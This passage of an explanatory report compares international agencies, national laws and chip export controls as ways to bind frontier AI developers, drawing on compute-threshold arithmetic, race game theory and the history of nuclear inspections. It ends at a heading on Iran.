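# How to bind every frontier AI developer: an international agency, enforceable law and chip controls compared

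## What does it mean to bind every frontier developer?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, only a few organisations fit that description, nearly all in the United States or China. They have made many promises about safety, but most of the international ones are voluntary, so a developer can drop them without breaking the law. A binding rule is one that a developer has a legal duty to follow. Proposals for binding rules on frontier AI usually start from a treaty backed by an international agency, national or regional law with real penalties, or control of the specialised chips used to train models. Most serious plans use more than one of these.

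Binding some developers is much easier than binding all of them, since any government can restrain the companies in its territory. But if the leaders stop and a rival six months behind continues, it reaches the same point six months later, and the rule has mostly changed who gets there first. The effect of binding only the leaders therefore depends on how far behind their rivals are.

### The developers and the distance between them

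Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Its November 2026 ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind at 60 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to the firm's page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. All three companies are based in California. So is Meta, which had the best score on one of the nine evaluations when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October. The Chinese contenders in that October ranking were Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and DeepSeek and Z.ai, which scored 32 each. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models.

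These Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models, so anyone can download and run them. That makes the lag fairly easy to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the score of the best open-weight model and found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. CAISI also gives comparable estimates, as do *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

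| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
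| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The spread probably comes partly from the tests. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or withheld answers. The best open-weight model trailed by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real lag longer still. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

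However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in hacking. It cited a Z.ai model that could build complete cyber exploits about as well as an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before. That gap is close to the six or seven months that Epoch found, and both are short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

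In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and a pact between the United States and China that binds no one else perhaps a couple of years. Open weights add another difficulty, because a rule that takes effect after they are published is mostly too late. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, and can strip out its safety restrictions for a few thousand dollars.

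### Where a rule can take hold

A treaty binds only the states that join it. They agree to forbid or limit something, and each must then impose that duty on the companies in its territory. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid the largest training runs and send inspectors to data centres.

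A law binds companies directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. No foreign government has to agree to it. But a government can punish a company only if the company has something within its jurisdiction, such as staff, assets or customers.

Physical control limits who can get chips. A developer that cannot get enough computing hardware cannot train a frontier model, regardless of what it or its government has agreed to. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This approach depends on a few firms dominating the chip supply chain, and sellers have little control over how buyers use chips after delivery.

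Each of these depends on the others. Inspectors can hardly check a treaty limit on training unless someone knows where the chips are, and an export ban is itself a national law, which the next government can repeal. Belfield proposes combining national regulation with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and reports breaches. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the plan also includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an American-led partnership with allies and industry.

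A rule can be legally binding without being enforced. The EU AI Act's duties for large models are law and apply once training passes a set size, but regulators learn that size from the developer. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check the figure or to find a training run that a developer left out. Enforcement therefore depends on honest reporting. The United States did enforce its policy on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment from American networks. This came years late, as the House Homeland Security Committee complains, but inspectors can at least check compliance by seeing whether a radio is still on its tower.

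### Compute, and why rules count it

Compute is the processing power that goes into training or running AI models. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the amount of AI hardware that has the processing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule or ban applies.

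An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the size above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The far stricter treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the same 40%, a cluster of 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

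People fear what AI models can do, but rules count compute mainly because algorithms, data and finished models are information, which is easy to copy and so hard to control. Compute, as Ansari sets out, is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site and a great deal of electricity. It is also excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical threshold. That threshold is still only a proxy for capability, and it becomes outdated. Compute for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, while the AI Act's threshold has no formula for automatic adjustment.

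### Why two rivals may race when both would rather stop

Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose between racing towards more capable AI and holding back. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two powers, A and B, both prefer joint restraint, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 1 to each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold back does not help if neither side can check it, because either side can get 4 by secretly breaking it while the other keeps it.

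Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to the rules, can make cheating worth less than holding back. Suppose B has a chance *d* of discovering A's secret racing in time to respond. B then races too, and A gets 1 minus a penalty *F*, such as sanctions or lost access to chips. On average, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *F*), or 4 − *d*(3 + *F*), while holding back is worth 3. A therefore does better to keep its word whenever *d* is greater than 1/(3 + *F*). If the only punishment is the collapse of the deal (*F* = 0), the chance of discovery must be above one in three. A penalty of 2 lowers that threshold to one in five. With no chance of discovery, no penalty is big enough, because it would never be imposed.

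An agreement can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race, and notes that an agreement based only on verification may make sudden defection easier.

Checking costs money, though, and in this table neither side would pay more than 2 for it, the difference between joint restraint and a joint race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches the same condition in a much fuller model of two rival countries, where a pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Both countries may still race even then, because the game has become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other and races if it expects the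 other to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds both forms of the game in Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis of arms build-ups.

Monitoring has to detect cheating early enough to be useful. In Gan's example, compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheats needs to catch up. The follower would need 12 months at the start but less than 6 after two years. The agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These inputs are assumptions about a scenario, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months.

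*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that real governments face the payoffs in this table, because states in a contest value their lead over a rival above safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that it depends on how much states fear losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider that catastrophe terrible enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, they face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt. If they fear it little, they race. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level, which is a concern because the measured lag is a matter of months. The model also includes a case where the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

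Another game shows that the case for joint restraint depends on the perceived risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma if only these points count. Over the whole race, a player in a safe pair expects 59 points and a player in an unsafe pair expects 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the player loses everything because of the accumulated risk. Joint safety is therefore the better outcome only if *p* is above about 13%. That threshold is specific to this game, but the same reasoning applies to governments. Inspectors can reassure a government that wants joint restraint and fears that the other side will cheat, but they give no reason for restraint to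 a government that thinks the danger is small and would rather race.

### Four tests for any proposal

A plan to bind frontier developers has to answer four questions, and the games above show why each matters.

1. Whom does it reach? The table has two players. A plan also has to cover the third country, the company with no assets abroad and the state project that nobody has announced.
2. Can anyone see a breach? This is the *d* of the formula, and it has to mean discovery early enough to act on.
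3. What follows a breach? Someone must be able and willing to impose the penalty, including on a powerful government.
4. How long does it keep working? Technology can wear a rule out, and so can politics. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. A new administration revoked it in January 2025, fifteen months later.

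## How would an international AI agency work?

Governments would set up an international AI agency by treaty to make rules for AI development and check that members follow them. No such agency exists yet. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ mainly because the researchers disagree about whether frontier training should stop, continue under supervision, or continue in one place only.

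### A halt run by the United States and China

The most detailed design is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, pays the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The council can act only if both countries agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries can join the treaty and may be invited to the council's discussions, but they have no vote unless the council adds them as members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one it has for nuclear inspections, which it accepts under an agreement with the United States and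 the IAEA although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Each member government has 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory, house it in a facility open to monitors, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster may have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members normally sell none to countries outside the treaty.

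The council can also order a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to a suspected site at short notice. The host government must open the site within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Members can keep running existing AI models, which is one of the main attractions of joining, but they cannot train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer can use only training methods from an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

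Models that predate the treaty need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty can recall the downloadable models, so the draft limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

The most intrusive provisions concern research. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁶ at the start, and the ban would have lost much of its effect. The draft therefore forbids or controls work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Monitors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have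 only about 5,000 researchers between them, which may make this practical. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI, and a group that small would be hard to find.

Neither the United States nor China is ready to sign this treaty, so the draft includes a possible path towards it. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate the ban and try out the inspections only after that, and the full treaty would come last. The chips could also be gathered in steps, with the largest data centres declared in the first 10 days and smaller ones later. That would suit inspectors who are still learning the work, but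 it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

A member can leave with 12 months' notice. Before it goes, it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that leaves to train a frontier model has a strong reason to refuse, because it would need those chips.

### National rules with a chip embargo behind them

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants frontier development to continue, and his plan starts with national law. A developer planning to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its government and, in time, submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plants already need safety cases. Regulators might later require developers to get permission as well. Data-centre owners would report how customers use their chips, and government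 testers would examine each model before its release.

An International AI Agency would align these national regimes and check that governments apply them. It would also help other countries share in the benefits of AI. Belfield takes this double role from the IAEA, which its statute requires both to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to keep its assistance out of military use. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. It would start with modest checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then add remote monitoring and finally inspections of data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model inspection agreement. A similar wait would be many times longer than any current developer's lead.

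A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to take part. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in a similar way. Stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Members would also keep a registry of who owns the chips, which could start with reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Only about one in 400,000 chips would be covered, so ordinary electronics would not be affected.

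Critics of the nuclear comparison object that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI now. Belfield replies that tests of each new generation of models will supply the evidence. That may persuade governments that already take part in the testing, but it is less likely to persuade others, most importantly China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of US-China hostility, China's objections to existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. The chip agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting the rules. If China declined, the plan would affect Chinese developers only by keeping chips from them.

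The plan also depends on national rules. The US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP has been revoked, so the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would need a new rule before an agency could certify the country.

### One training run under both plans

A company that planned to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about five months on a cluster of 10,000 H100s. That much compute is two and a half times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

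Scher and colleagues' treaty would make the run illegal, because it is 50 times over the limit. The company's chips are already in a registered facility with monitors on site, so the company would have to deceive the monitors to start the run. It could apply for an exemption, but exemptions are meant for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. In theory, it could train a model up to 10²⁴ FLOP and then continue in instalments of 10²³ FLOP, the limit for later training. It would need nearly 500 instalments, and both inspectors would have to approve each one. If the company instead used 16 H100s outside the monitored system, the run would take about 250 years.

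Under Belfield's plan, the run is legal. It is half the size that triggers advance notice, so the company can begin without telling the regulator, although the data centre's owner would report the site and how heavily customers use it. The first serious check comes when the company wants to release the model, because testing before release is required even below the threshold. The regulator could then ask for more tests, further training or stronger protections against misuse. But a company that kept the model for its own use, perhaps to speed up its research, would not face that check.

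Here the international agency would only confirm that the national regulator does its job. If the company were in a country without an adequate regulator, the chip agreement should already have stopped it from importing 10,000 advanced chips. If the company doubled the run to 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to provide the advance notice and the safety case. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the doubling would make no difference.

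### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how countries regulate AI and certify the countries that meet them. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organization would not license them.

The idea is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In aviation, if a country supervises its airlines badly, other countries can bar those airlines from their airports. The airlines then have a reason to want stricter supervision at home.

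For AI, the penalty would be loss of trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Sanctions often fail because each government wants the others to bear the cost. To address this, Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the bans a condition of certification, so a country that stopped could lose its own certificate. They also want the organisation to offer monitoring to countries that lack the expertise, which would make joining cheaper for developing countries.

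Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could start with a few major countries, which would agree on standards and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. This should work well on a small country that wants to export software or host data centres. It seems less likely to work on the United States or China, because a ban on their goods would also hurt the countries that imposed it.

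The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes, on the grounds that arms control will be slower and harder and that civilian rules can serve as a trial for it. Private companies did most frontier development when Trager and colleagues wrote, and they still do. But a government could avoid the rules by moving its best project into the defence ministry.

### Rules that tighten after a warning

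Governments would have to be alarmed already to agree to a halt. They could sign a conditional treaty with less alarm, because it sets out now what they will do if the danger becomes clear. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and management from the start. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable.

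Some proposals have more than one warning level. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that has two. If a model's risk exceeds a "tolerable" level, only a joint international laboratory may develop it. If the risk exceeds an "unacceptable" level, nobody may develop the model until adequate safety and control methods exist.

Such an agreement could appeal to a government that thinks the danger is small and would rather race. That government expects the warning will never come, so it gives up little by signing. A more worried government gets a commitment it could not obtain in any other form.

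It would be hard to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require action, because auditors would rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and these are still unreliable. Rewording a question can change the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might prove dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be no help to an amateur who wants to build a weapon. He recommends tests whose results would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help.

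Miotti and Wasil would avoid some of this by requiring developers to show that a model is safe. Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the warning level itself, because the evidence will usually be unclear. Training would then continue if inspectors had to prove danger, but stop if developers had to prove safety, which would turn the conditional treaty into something close to a halt.

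Scher and colleagues have a different objection to waiting: the warning may come from a model that already exists. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and find many more chips. A conditional treaty could reduce this problem by registering chips and training inspectors before any warning. But that preparation would cost money and reveal secrets, so governments would give up more by signing.

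### One licensed laboratory

Several proposals would allow only a single international laboratory to do the most advanced work. In one reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) Bilge's draft treaty would have a Joint AI Safety Laboratory take over at 10²³ FLOP and would bar even that laboratory from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The imagined run above would be twice that limit.

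A monopoly simplifies inspection. If only one site may train above the threshold, any large run elsewhere is a breach, and inspectors do not have to judge how dangerous it is. A monopoly also removes the race between members, who would all be working on the same project.

Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would begin as a pilot and absorb the other projects later. His reasons are partly financial, since he projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, because AI has military uses and the partners would not share it with rivals. He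 admits that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending.

The obvious danger is concentrated power, because whoever controls the laboratory controls the most capable AI in the world, and no competitor would be close enough to expose a mistake or resist an abuse. Belfield responds by ranking a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgement, and they assume that the allies have a real say, which they might not have in a project that the United States leads and mostly pays for.

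Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison in defence of the halt they propose. They expect that, without any agreement, a private company would build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. But they do not want a joint laboratory to start now, because an international body would know no better than a company how to make such a system safe. They would accept a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

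A laboratory that excludes China also cannot bind every developer. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and theft. An allied monopoly might end the race among Western companies but give China a stronger reason to race.

### Why the thresholds differ

The compute thresholds in these plans range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100,000. The table adds the EU AI Act and a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for comparison.

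| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval by inspectors |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation to international standards |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | International regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
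| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Belfield | 10²⁶ | Advance notice and risk assessment |

Much of the difference between the thresholds comes from their purposes. Belfield's should cover a few very large runs by companies that can easily handle the paperwork, and exempt everyone else. If it misses a run it should have covered, regulators can still test the model before release. Scher and colleagues want to prevent an irreversible disaster. Since no one knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, they chose a level at which models seemed harmless in 2025 and left a margin for better algorithms.

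The two kinds of threshold also move in opposite directions over time. Belfield wants his to rise as frontier runs grow, so that it continues to cover only the largest. With compute doubling every six months, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would have reached 10²⁷ by the middle of 2025. A threshold that marks danger has to fall, because each year a developer can do more with the same compute. A threshold of 10²⁷ would be 20 times too high to cover the imagined run, which makes it a poor choice for a ban, though it would still be a sensible point at which to ask the largest developers for a safety case.

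Authors also disagree about which compute to count. Some include only a model's initial training, while others would add later training or even the compute used to run it. Scher and colleagues count any process that changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. They leave out improvements that come from better prompts or letting a model work longer on each problem.

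### Vetoes, secrets and slow amendments

Critics could object that a two-member council would let two countries govern AI for everyone. The two could amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects where power already lies, and that a small council can act fast.

An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes the alternative, with a 15-member council. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, and the other parties elect countries to the remaining ten. All parties meet at least once a year to decide policy and the budget, with one vote each.

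The change matters most for inspections. In the earlier version, a majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, so China or the United States could lose the vote and have to admit inspectors. The later version requires consensus, so each of these two countries, the ones that most need watching, can block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both governments run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's information. A refusal would also look suspicious. Still, the veto seriously weakens the treaty as a check on its two main members, though they might not sign without it.

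Trade secrets raise a similar conflict between trust and access. Inspectors who read a company's training code could learn much of what makes its models good. To limit this, the later draft requires logs of access, keeps data at the site where possible and forbids inspectors to carry away storage devices. But its technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a breach. That protects companies better, but two suspicious governments would have to trust the agency without seeing that information.

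Belfield would limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors away from companies almost entirely and rely on domestic regulators. Both limits protect secrets, but they give a rival government less reason to believe what it is told. Secrets can also leak without inspectors. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is supposed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

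AI changes faster than governments usually amend treaties. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators may need to revise compute thresholds every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to revise them. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and each member would have a veto over that decision too.

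The need for consensus, which they regard as a protection, prevents either power from relaxing the rules alone only while the technology stands still. If the research ban leaks and algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year, so a government that wants weaker rules can get them by vetoing updates.

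## What does the record of nuclear and chemical inspections show?

Many of these designs borrow from the IAEA, whose inspectors have checked nuclear sites for more than sixty years. The IAEA reports that they carried out over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. Their record provides evidence on two of the four tests set out earlier: whether anyone can detect a breach, and what happens after one is detected.

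### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must first declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the current rules, it also submits the design of any new facility as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can plan their checks and later compare the building with the drawings.

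Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. It measures its stock at regular intervals, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount measured there. The difference should be zero for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but it rarely is for powders and liquids, because measurements are imperfect. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors cannot rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for several bombs, using its accounts alone.

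Nuclear inspectors are away from a site most of the time, so they leave cameras running and put seals on containers. If a seal is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras and seals also make it harder to borrow material from another site for an inspection, or to replace real fuel with dummies. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists both tricks.

On a visit, inspectors test a random sample of items. If 10 of 1,000 fuel rods are dummies, testing 67 rods gives an even chance of finding at least one, and testing about 260 gives a 95% chance. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later.

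All of this concerns places that a country has declared. To look for undeclared ones, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a country reports more of its activities and admits inspectors to more places. If the inspectors find no sign of hidden material there either, the IAEA draws a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had done so for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63, according to an EU statement to the agency's board.

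When inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's director general takes it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds a country in non-compliance, it must report this to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that it depends on the Council and individual governments for heavier penalties. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its sanctions.

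### How much, and how fast

The system aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The table below combines the IAEA's current amounts and conversion times with detection goals from an older edition of its glossary, held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Those goals apply to countries for which the IAEA has not drawn a "broader conclusion".

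| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

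For the most dangerous materials, the target time for detecting a loss is too long. A country that had everything else ready could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts before inspectors on a monthly schedule noticed it was missing.

The quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting that figure would roughly double the number of inspections, and the agency is already short of money. Similar budget pressure could easily lead governments to choose a compute threshold that inspectors can afford to check.

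### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and South Africa

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites in the 1980s without finding a breach. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with a Security Council mandate discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, but in buildings they had not entered. The IAEA had missed the programme because it looked only where Iraq had told it to, and this failure led to the Additional Protocol. The response to Iraq's breach was forceful, but Iraq had just lost a war.

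Detection worked in North Korea. The country accepted inspections in 1992, and within months the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The case reached the Security Council by April, but the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, declared its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Scher and colleagues' rule that a departing member must first give up its chips would address this kind of exit if it could be enforced.

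Both detection and response failed in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA had not known about. The agency later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the ruins and allowed one visit, in 2008, when inspectors found uranium particles. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, which took no action. Progress came only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspection efforts there.

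South Africa is the main success. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors visited the sites, interviewed staff and compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any weapons. The IAEA had not detected the programme while it was running, but South Africa was then outside the treaty, so inspectors had no general right to look. The case is good evidence that inspectors can confirm that a weapons programme has ended when the government wants to prove it.

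### Iran since the 2015 deal

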